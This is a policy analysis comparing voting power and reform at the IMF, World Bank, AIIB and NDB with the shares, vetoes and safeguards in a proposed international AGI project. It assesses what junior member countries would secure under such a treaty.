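Voting thresholds are another possible explanation for the difference, since the United States can on its own block a change to IMF quotas but not an issue of new World Bank shares. The thresholds cannot easily explain why the World Bank's own reviews produced a realignment in 2018 but none in 2020 or 2025. Competition from the AIIB, which grew over the same period, cannot easily explain this either.

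The AIIB may have helped bring about the 2018 agreement, but other causes are easier to document. The World Bank wanted more capital, and its members had already committed to regular shareholding reviews. There is no comparable sign that the AIIB affected the IMF. In July 2025 the BRICS (2025) governments were still asking for a realignment of quotas, in a statement that also supported keeping the IMF at the centre of the world's financial safety net.

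An alternative institution can even reduce the pressure for reform. Once China had somewhere else to invest its money and exercise leadership, over-represented members of the World Bank could tell themselves that China no longer needed concessions there. A government's threat to leave gives other members a reason to compromise before the government acts on it, but not necessarily afterwards.

### Whether AIIB founders took fewer World Bank projects

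Competition should matter more if borrowers take business away from the World Bank. Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2025), in *Strategic Evaluations*, write that AIIB founders appear to have turned away from some World Bank projects. They studied 155 countries that borrowed from the World Bank between 1992 and 2019, including 31 developing countries that helped found the AIIB.

Founders and other borrowers were already following different trends before 2016, so a simple comparison before and after the AIIB opened could mislead. The researchers instead estimated how many new infrastructure projects each founder would have had if it had not joined. They used its own past, other countries' projects and underlying trends that the measured factors might miss, and controlled for income, population, debt, elections and political closeness to the United States, among other factors. In simplified form:

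effect = average of (actual projects − estimated projects without founding the AIIB)

The average founder had an estimated 0.66 fewer new World Bank infrastructure projects a year than it otherwise would have had, a fall of about 22 per cent, from three to about 2.3. The fall was largest in 2017. By 2019 it was smaller, and the range of likely values included zero, so the effect may have been temporary. The pandemic then changed World Bank lending too much for later years to show whether it was.

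Two checks make the result more convincing. When the researchers tested 2014 as a false opening date for the AIIB, they found no effect before the real date. Founders also took no fewer World Bank projects in sectors outside infrastructure, such as health and education, in which the AIIB did not yet lend. Those projects should have fallen too if the United States or the World Bank had been punishing founders generally.

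The value of World Bank infrastructure loans to founders also seemed to fall, but this is less certain than the fall in the number of projects because the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Governments may have preferred fewer, larger loans, which would reduce their dealings with World Bank staff without much reducing what they borrowed.

The founders' reasons for cutting back are also unclear. The number of World Bank projects fell even among founders that had not yet borrowed from the AIIB, so the new bank was not simply replacing World Bank loans one for one. The researchers suggest that founders preferred a lender with fewer conditions, or wanted to press the World Bank to reform. Founders may instead have been borrowing more from China directly, which the main model does not control for. Many were also improving their relations with China in other ways at the same time.

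Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2024), in *In-Group Punishment in International Relations*, studied the American director's votes at the World Bank. They found that the United States became more likely to oppose or abstain on new projects for founders of a rival bank, but only for those founders that were closer to the United States. A friendly government could therefore lose some American goodwill by joining such a bank, although the United States could not block a World Bank project alone.

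*Strategic Evaluations* examines whether the World Bank responded more gently, by reviewing founders' completed projects more favourably to keep their business. Favourable reviews would be much easier to grant than votes, because no other member would have to give anything up. Competition could therefore improve how the World Bank treats a borrower without changing the distribution of power.

### How large the alternatives are

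The new banks are still small compared with the World Bank. The table uses fiscal-year 2025 figures from the World Bank and calendar-year figures from the AIIB (2026), the New Development Bank and DevelopmentAid's *ADB scaled up operations to $29.3 Billion in 2025*. The categories differ slightly, but not enough to affect the comparison.

| Lender | Financing in 2025 | As a share of the World Bank's |
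|---|---|---|
| World Bank (IBRD and IDA) | $80.7 billion | 100% |
| Asian Development Bank | $29.3 billion | 36% |
| AIIB | $10.6 billion | 13% |
| NDB | $3.2 billion | 4% |

The AIIB plans to raise its annual financing to $17 billion by 2030, according to AIIB (2026). Even then, it would provide about a fifth of what the World Bank provides now, and the target includes private money that the AIIB helps to raise. The NDB had approved $43 billion in total by the end of 2025 but had paid out only $24.2 billion. Its governors approved a new strategy for 2027–2031 in September 2026.

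The AIIB has also financed more than 130 of its about 360 projects alongside other multilateral lenders, including 56 with the World Bank. Eight of the NDB's 19 new projects in 2025 had another multilateral bank as a partner. Co-financing gives a borrower more money but leaves it less able to use one lender as an alternative to the other.

Access to the new banks is also uneven. The AIIB concentrates on Asia, and the NDB lends mainly to its founders. Malawi had joined neither by mid-2026, so it still depended on the World Bank and other existing lenders. Countries with the fewest votes in the old institutions can also lack good alternatives to them.

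### Dollars, ratings and Russia

Development banks lend much more than their members pay in, so they have to borrow from investors. The AIIB has the top rating from all three major credit-rating agencies. It reports that in 2025 it borrowed $10.2 billion and sold three large dollar bonds registered with the US securities regulator. The United States has no vote in the AIIB, but the bank still borrows from American investors and has to follow the rules that protect them.

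In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the NDB put new transactions in Russia on hold, and the AIIB suspended its business with Russia and Belarus. Western sanctions had made it difficult to deal with many Russian borrowers, and investors might have charged the banks more or stopped buying their bonds if they had kept lending there. Russia was an equal founder of the NDB and the AIIB's third-largest shareholder, but it still lost access to new loans.

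The halt appears to have lasted, since the NDB's figures show that it paid out money in only four of its five founding countries in 2025. But Russia has kept its role in running the bank, and the governors held their annual meeting in Moscow in May 2026, according to Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *New Development Bank 11th Annual Meeting in Moscow* (2026). A member can keep its votes and its place at meetings while losing the financing that was its main reason for joining.

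The NDB has tried to reduce its dependence on the dollar. In 2025, 46 per cent of its new financing was in members' own currencies, mostly Chinese renminbi, and the rest was in dollars. That year the bank raised 25 billion renminbi (about $3.5 billion) on China's domestic bond market and $1.5 billion from dollar bonds. It priced another 7 billion renminbi of bonds in September 2026.

This shift reduces American influence over the NDB but may increase China's. The bank now raises much of its money on a market that the Chinese authorities regulate, and no other founder has one of similar size. China has the same number of votes as Brazil or South Africa, so it cannot outvote the rest, but the other members would find it difficult to replace that funding if relations deteriorated.

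### Junior members under China

The AIIB gives China the kinds of advantages the United States has at the IMF and World Bank. Its charter places the head office in Beijing. The president must come from the region but need not be Chinese, yet both presidents so far have been former Chinese vice-ministers of finance. Zou Jiayi was elected to succeed Jin Liqun in January 2026 (Caproasia, 2025), and no candidate could have won without Chinese support.

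Some American officials have criticised the governance of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and the Congressional Research Service (2023) noted that China's vote was much larger than that of India, the second-largest member. When the bank opened, China's vote was about three and a half times India's. At the World Bank, the United States' vote is a little under three times China's, so the objection applies there too.

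The most serious public dispute came in 2023, when the AIIB's head of communications, a Canadian, resigned and alleged that the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank. One official's allegation does not establish how the bank makes decisions. Canada nevertheless began a review and suspended its participation indefinitely, and the Congressional Research Service still listed Canada's participation as suspended in June 2026. The AIIB kept its top ratings and continued to expand, so the suspension put little visible pressure on it to change.

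## What junior membership in a joint AI project would secure

Governments that wanted more votes than the World Bank would give them could found another bank, but members of a joint AI project might not be free to start a rival project. Under the most specific plan for such a project, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), members would agree not to train the most advanced AI systems outside the project.

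The note, from the research organisation Forethought, is a work in progress, and its author expects many of its details to be wrong. But it includes a draft treaty with exact shares and voting rules, so it is possible to work out what a junior member would get. The project's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the note defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

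Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) calls its plan for a joint project "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Under it, the United States would run the project from day to day, and other countries would have meaningful influence over only a few decisions. This should make the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

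### Shares and votes in the draft treaty

The project would have nine founders. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with one another. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the semiconductor industry. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy equity later, but only countries could vote.

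| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

A country is in good standing if it has not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. Votes are in proportion to equity, and ordinary decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and, in the author's main proposal, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. They include:

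- which company develops the AI;
- limits on the goals and values that the company gives it;
- when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights, the numbers that anyone needs in order to run it;
- whether to exclude a country that wants to join, and which non-members are in good standing;
- enforcement of the rules and amendments to the treaty.

The table shows what each group could do if all the equity carried votes.

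| Group | Share of votes | Pass an ordinary decision | Block a major decision by votes | Block a major decision under the founders' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes | Yes | No |
| The eight other founders | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| All non-founders | 33% | No | No | No |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | No | Yes | Yes |

The United States would make every ordinary decision alone, which it cannot do at the IMF. Other members' votes could never change the result, as Luxembourg's could not in the early European Economic Community. The list of major decisions omits the budget, the size of training runs and the price of access to models, so the United States would apparently control all three.

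The United States would also have a veto over major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes, since the other members hold only 48 per cent. To pass one, it would need another 14.7 percentage points, and the eight other founders together hold 15. It would therefore need almost all of them if every non-founder were opposed, but could do without several if some non-founders agreed.

The founders' rule gives junior members much more protection. Six of the nine founders must agree to a major decision, so any four can block it, however little equity they have. New Zealand's vote would count as much as that of the United States. The rule resembles the IMF's requirement that three-fifths of members accept a charter amendment, but it also covers the deployment of models and the goals they pursue.

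However, the draft treaty's voting clause omits the founders' rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. This is probably a slip, because the author includes the rule in the summary and the main proposal. Without it, the eight junior founders could block a major decision only if non-founders with more than 18 per cent of the votes joined them.

Small founders might also lack a seat on the board, which is open only to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. If the eight divided their 15 per cent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2 per cent.

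#### Equity that carries no votes

The calculations change if companies buy much of the equity, because their holdings carry no votes. If N is the number of percentage points of equity without votes, then:

US share of votes = 52 ÷ (100 − N)

The US share reaches two-thirds when N is 22.

| Equity without votes | US share of votes | Other founders' share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 15.0% |
| Half of the later investors' 23 points | 58.8% | 16.9% |
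| 22 points | 66.7% | 19.2% |
| All 23 points | 67.5% | 19.5% |
| All 23 points and the 10 for countries in good standing | 77.6% | 22.4% |

Companies and individuals would have to buy nearly all the equity on offer to bring the United States to two-thirds of the votes. But the project would sell this equity in stages, and unsold equity carries no votes. Unless the treaty counted unsold equity in the total, the United States would start with at least 67.5 per cent.

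The 10 per cent for countries in good standing may not carry votes either, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If none of it carried votes, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 points.

With two-thirds of the votes, the United States could make major decisions alone unless the founders' rule applied, so junior founders would need to get that rule into the treaty itself. The United States would also have a reason to prefer companies to governments as investors, because companies would bring the same money without diluting its vote.

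### How members could change the terms later

The draft has no equivalent of the IMF's regular quota reviews. An amendment would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could veto any cut in its own share. Members would instead replace the whole treaty with permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This idea comes from Intelsat, where it worked.

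#### Intelsat's renegotiation

The United States could have built a satellite network alone. It had a large technological lead, and COMSAT, the company Congress created for the purpose, easily raised $200 million from investors (Hadshar 2025, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*). The United States chose an international organisation largely to win support in developing countries during the Cold War. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

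The interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes and guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network, based on international telephone traffic. The calculation also counted very long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which raised the American share. As at the IMF, the choice of formula affected who had power.

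Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the United States' votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of them, including budgets and contracts, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 per cent of the votes, so if all three sided with the United States, European governments could delay these decisions but not stop them.

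At Intelsat, before the 60 days had passed, opponents needed about 69 per cent of the non-American votes to block an important decision. They would need almost the same share under Forethought's two-thirds rule, so the founders' rule is the main improvement on what America's allies had in 1964. In practice, though, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously.

The interim agreements also required the United States to convene talks on permanent ones. The talks began in February 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. They capped the US share of votes at 40 per cent, ended COMSAT's management of the system by 1979 and made it easier for members to set up regional networks. The United States gave up its majority within nine years, but it has kept its IMF veto for eighty years.

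Hadshar's account suggests why. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, and the United States cared most about early choices, such as the type of satellite. It was willing to give up later influence for control at the start.

This exchange would be much worse for junior members of an AI project. Early decisions about what a powerful system can do, and whom it obeys, could matter more than anything members decided later. The American lead might also grow. Under Forethought's timetable, the United States could keep its majority while the project built AGI and for up to five years afterwards.

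The draft also has no fallback if members fail to agree on permanent terms, so the United States could keep the interim ones by rejecting every alternative. A stronger clause would reduce the US share to 40 per cent on a fixed date unless members agreed otherwise. The United States would then need the other members' agreement to keep its majority, whereas at the IMF, countries that want change need US agreement.

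#### Ratification and money

A national legislature could still delay a change that members had agreed to, as happened with the 2010 IMF reform, which took effect about five years after the governors' vote. The draft contains no rules on ratification. By the time members agreed to reduce the American share, junior members would already have paid for data centres and stopped their own frontier training, while Congress might see little reason to hurry. Writing the reduction into the original treaty would avoid a second round of ratification.

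Junior members would have more influence before they paid than afterward. The author expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. The eight junior founders would owe $150 billion of that. The project would sell more equity to finance later runs, so governments could ask for better terms at each sale. But companies could buy the same equity, which would weaken the governments' bargaining position.

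### Influence and access outside the vote

The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and the author names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possibilities. All three are American or American-owned. US officials could easily contact their engineers, who would know far more about the system than most of the board. At the IMF, a large shareholder can influence a loan while staff are still preparing it, and an AI project would offer similar opportunities throughout the design of a model.

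The United States can also give these companies legal orders. Kahn (2026) reported in June that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

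Global access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The ban on foreign nationals had covered citizens of all eight countries that Forethought proposes as junior founders.

Later in 2026 the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to show unreleased models to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced systems for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The US government reversed its request in October, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, which cites the Telegraph.

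British AI minister Kanishka Narayan had lobbied for this change. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A treaty would give members a stronger legal claim than the United Kingdom had. But Forethought's draft does not exempt members from US export controls, and enforcing the treaty against the United States would be a major decision, which the United States could veto. Stone expects a leading state to override the rules only when it cares intensely about the outcome, but with advanced AI it might care that much most of the time.

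#### What members could count on

Like the IMF, the project would guarantee some benefits and leave others to later decisions.

| Benefit | Fixed by the draft | Left to later decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | A member's share, in proportion to its investment; a smaller share for other countries in good standing | How the project earns profits and when it pays them out |
| Models | The right to buy access to those the project makes available | Which models, when and at what price |
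| Chips | Members' right to buy advanced ones | How many the project leaves for members |
| Good standing | The criteria | Whether a country meets them |

Countries in good standing would receive their 10 per cent of the equity without investing. They would divide half of it equally and the other half by population, which would give Malawi about 0.04 per cent of all the equity. That is more than its share of new SDRs at the IMF and slightly less than its voting share there. Malawi would gain little by paying to become a member, because its extra votes could not affect any decision.

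The right to buy access is much weaker than it sounds, because the project would decide which models to offer. A poor country might receive money from a system it could not use. If the country lost its good standing, it would apparently need American consent to regain it, because decisions about standing need two-thirds of the votes.

### The loss of an outside option

Members would promise not to train any model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations (FLOP) unless the project approved. They would also have to accept checks that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The project could change the limit, and the United States could apparently do so alone, since this is not on the list of major decisions.

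Lipscy argues that institutions adjust faster when members can go elsewhere. The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, and a dissatisfied member that started training its own frontier model could lose its access to AI-related trade. It would also have to rebuild the teams and computing capacity it had given up.

A serious argument for the ban is that a project without close competitors could pause to test a dangerous system, whereas the people running a project in a race might feel that they had to continue. Junior members also have an interest in the project being able to pause. A narrower ban that ended automatically for any member that lost access to the project's models could keep much of this benefit.

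#### How good the alternatives are

Few junior members could build a frontier model alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Robinson, Segerie and colleagues, 2025) argues that a group of "bridge powers" could do so by pooling their resources. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, and concludes that mid-sized economies probably cannot develop frontier AI independently.

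The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has proposed a European joint AI project named after the physics laboratory CERN. Its members would at first be countries in the European Union and the European Economic Area, with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The initial members would keep ultimate control, and later members could have more limited access to sensitive technology.

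The European Commission has already begun a smaller official project. It chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model that works in all 24 official EU languages and has more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable values in an AI system). The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports that anyone will be able to use it. A model of that size would not necessarily match the best American ones, but the work would give European governments experience to build on.

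These alternatives would be most useful before governments signed a treaty with the United States. Forethought's author suggests that other democracies form a coalition first and then negotiate together. European governments did this over Intelsat, and the United States insisted on including Japan, Canada and Australia to counterbalance them. A coalition could threaten to continue with its own project if the terms were poor. That threat would be much weaker once its members had accepted the ban on frontier training.

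#### Official initiatives in 2026

Some recent government initiatives would share research or oversight instead of ownership. In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a plan to use AI in science, give researchers more access to advanced computing, and try new ways of funding research, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). The United Kingdom wants to use its G20 presidency to negotiate a single set of principles and standards for frontier AI.

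Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission went further in September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they called for mandatory testing before companies release frontier models. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and check compliance. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.

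The signatories included Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. If these four agreed on testing requirements within Forethought's project, they would be just enough founders to block the deployment of a model that failed those requirements. They could not make the United States pay for better tests, because the budget would be an ordinary decision.

### Safeguards that do not depend on votes

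A government that controls the data centres might ignore a vote it lost. The Forethought proposal therefore includes physical and technical safeguards against the United States taking over the project.

#### Shutdown switches

Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The draft does not specify how many leaders would have to act. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a more precise version. Several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which keep running only while they receive enough of these messages.

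If M countries hold keys and the data centres need messages from N of them to keep running, then M − N + 1 countries can shut the data centres down by staying silent. With nine keys and a requirement of six messages, any four founders could halt the project, the same number that could block a major decision. If the data centres needed all nine messages, one founder could halt the project, and so could a hacker who disrupted one government's system.

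A switch cannot recover a model that someone has already copied. Half of the computing capacity would be on American territory, where US engineers could try to disable the switches. Shutting down the project would also cut off services that the junior members themselves used. The BRICS governments hesitated to stop lending to the IMF for a similar reason, and a government that depended on AI for its hospitals or defence would have more to lose.

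#### Divided model weights

The project would encrypt each model's weights and give every founder part of the decryption key, so that six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Standard cryptographic methods can split a key so that any six parts reconstruct it and five reveal nothing about it.

This would protect a model in storage better than one in use. Computers normally have to decrypt a model's weights to run it, and whoever controls the computers may then be able to copy the weights. Special hardware can make copying harder, but the founders would have to trust its designers. The author proposes the arrangement only "if technically feasible".

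The project's researchers would still know how to train the model after its weights were divided. If the United States kept those researchers and half of the computing capacity, it could probably train a replacement. Dividing the weights would delay a takeover and make it more expensive, and the delay could give other governments time to respond.

#### Data centres in several countries

The other half of the computing capacity would be in the junior founders' countries. Bostrom points out that if the United States broke the agreement, one of those governments could, as a last resort, seize the equipment on its territory. It would then have the chips, but it might not have the latest model or the software needed to run it.

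The United States may also have legal control over chips abroad. In November 2026 it introduced a rule on how companies may use advanced American-controlled chips after export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule places obligations on foreign data centre operators as well as on suppliers. US regulators had earlier advised that export controls did not cover providing computing power as a service.

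The rule took effect on 19 November and covers certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other restricted places. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some operators already doing so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The article cites an unnamed person familiar with the operations of Moonshot, a Chinese developer, who said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas capacity.

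The rule does not target the proposed founders. But it extended American control without the consent of the countries hosting the data centres, and a later US government could do so again. Junior founders would therefore need a treaty commitment exempting the project's chips from such rules.

#### Control over chip supply

Some junior members could withhold technology that the project needs, a kind of power that most IMF members lack. Hadshar notes that the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC provide parts of the semiconductor supply chain that nobody can currently replace. If the Netherlands withheld ASML's chip-making machines, the project could not easily buy them elsewhere. The United States did not depend on its allies' technology in this way when it founded Intelsat.

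This leverage works slowly, because stopping the supply of new machines does not switch off chips the project already has. It would also weaken if the United States built its own supply chain or acquired enough chips to develop AGI. Governments with this leverage would therefore do best to use it while negotiating the treaty.

Taiwan could not use its position as a supplier to bargain as a founder, because the proposal leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chances of Chinese participation. It could join later as "Chinese Taipei". Countries such as New Zealand would be founders without supplying anything comparable. Most poor countries would have neither a founder's vote nor control over essential equipment.

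### Buying shares instead of joining a treaty

Bostrom proposes that governments and individuals buy shares in one or more AI companies, probably American ones. This "open global investment" model would need no new international organisation, so governments could start much sooner. Investors would rely on established property law, and the US government would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell.

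Foreign ownership might protect a project in a way that a treaty does not. If wealthy and politically influential people in many countries, including the United States, owned part of an AI company, they would have a financial reason to oppose an American takeover. Other governments could also regulate the company's products in their own countries. They might be able to sue the company in US courts if it had a legal duty to benefit the public.

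A large investment would not necessarily bring much control. As an illustration, Bostrom imagines three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company had 1,000 shares, one in the top class and the rest in the lowest, the owner of the top-class share could outvote all the other shareholders combined, by 1,000 votes to 999. A foreign government would need to know which class it could buy.

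The US government could still restrict exports, block the sale of a model and collect most of the company's taxes. It can already limit foreign ownership and voting rights in companies that matter to national security. Bostrom acknowledges that rivals might continue their own AI projects for these reasons. When all foreigners lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, a foreign shareholder in the company would have lost it too.

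Poor countries would again be at a disadvantage, because they have little money to invest. Bostrom argues that a purely American government project would be worse, since it would exclude almost 96 per cent of the world's population from ownership. He estimates that global stock ownership has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, where 1 would mean that one person owned everything. If all Americans held equal shares and nobody else held any, the coefficient would be 0.96. His criticism of nationalisation is fair, but ownership through the stock market would still be unequal.

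His model is better for governments that mainly want a share of the profits and want to keep their own AI programmes, since buying shares would not by itself oblige them to end those programmes. Forethought's treaty offers the founders more control over how the project deploys AI. A junior member that cared most about safety would have good reason to prefer the treaty if it included the founders' rule.

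### Where the comparison with the IMF fails

Money is easier to replace than access to advanced AI. When the US Congress held up the IMF's quota increase, other members lent the IMF more. They could not have responded so easily if the United States had withheld something only it had. A government can also spend an IMF loan it has already received even if its relations with Washington deteriorate, whereas a company can cut off access to a model at once.

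The IMF's dominant member also has lasting reasons for restraint, because it needs other countries to contribute and to accept the IMF's decisions. An AI project could make the United States less dependent on other countries by automating research or strengthening its armed forces. A member that had gained a decisive military advantage might no longer care whether the others left. Hadshar asks whether any agreement could still be enforceable then, which cannot be determined from the record of the IMF or the World Bank.

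The speed of AI development makes slow ratification much more harmful. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In METR's 2026 figures, this is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026. The later figure is a lower bound because METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

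That change took three years, about as long as Congress alone held up the IMF reform. If members of an AI project had agreed in 2023 on rules for the systems of the day, and a similar delay had followed, then by the time the rules took effect the systems would have been capable of tasks more than 250 times as long as those they could do in 2023.

Regulation of any kind may struggle to keep up with very rapid AI progress, which Bostrom compares to a military campaign in which commanders have to use their judgement as conditions change. If he is right, many of the most important choices could be operational ones that nobody has time to bring to a board. In Forethought's project, the United States would control most operational choices, so the junior members' power over major decisions might matter least when AI was advancing fastest.

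### Whether a weak seat is better than none

The best argument for joining is that the alternative may be worse. A Forethought paper argues that if the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, other countries would have little control over it and little share in its benefits, and might end up with no power at all. On that assumption, even a limited right to block deployment would be valuable. Almost every state has joined the IMF for a similar reason, despite the American veto.

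Whether this argument holds depends on what a government gives up by joining. Suppose membership is worth 100 to a country if the United States keeps its promises and nothing if it does not, while the country's best alternative is worth 20. The country should join if it thinks the United States is more than 20 per cent likely to keep its promises. If a coalition could build an alternative worth 60, that likelihood would have to be above 60 per cent.

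The numbers are invented, and a broken promise could leave a country worse off than if it got nothing, since it would have stopped its own research and might depend on the project's models. But the example shows why junior members could reasonably reach different answers. The Netherlands, Japan and Germany have essential industries and could help build an alternative, so they have good reason to reject a treaty without the founders' rule or protection against export controls. The United States would probably take such a refusal seriously.

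Malawi has no such leverage and would not be a founder. It could receive its share of the profits and buy access to some models by remaining in good standing, and it would give up almost nothing in return because it has no frontier AI programme. It would do better to press for guaranteed access to useful models than for a slightly larger vote, and it would need some of the founders to make that demand before they signed.
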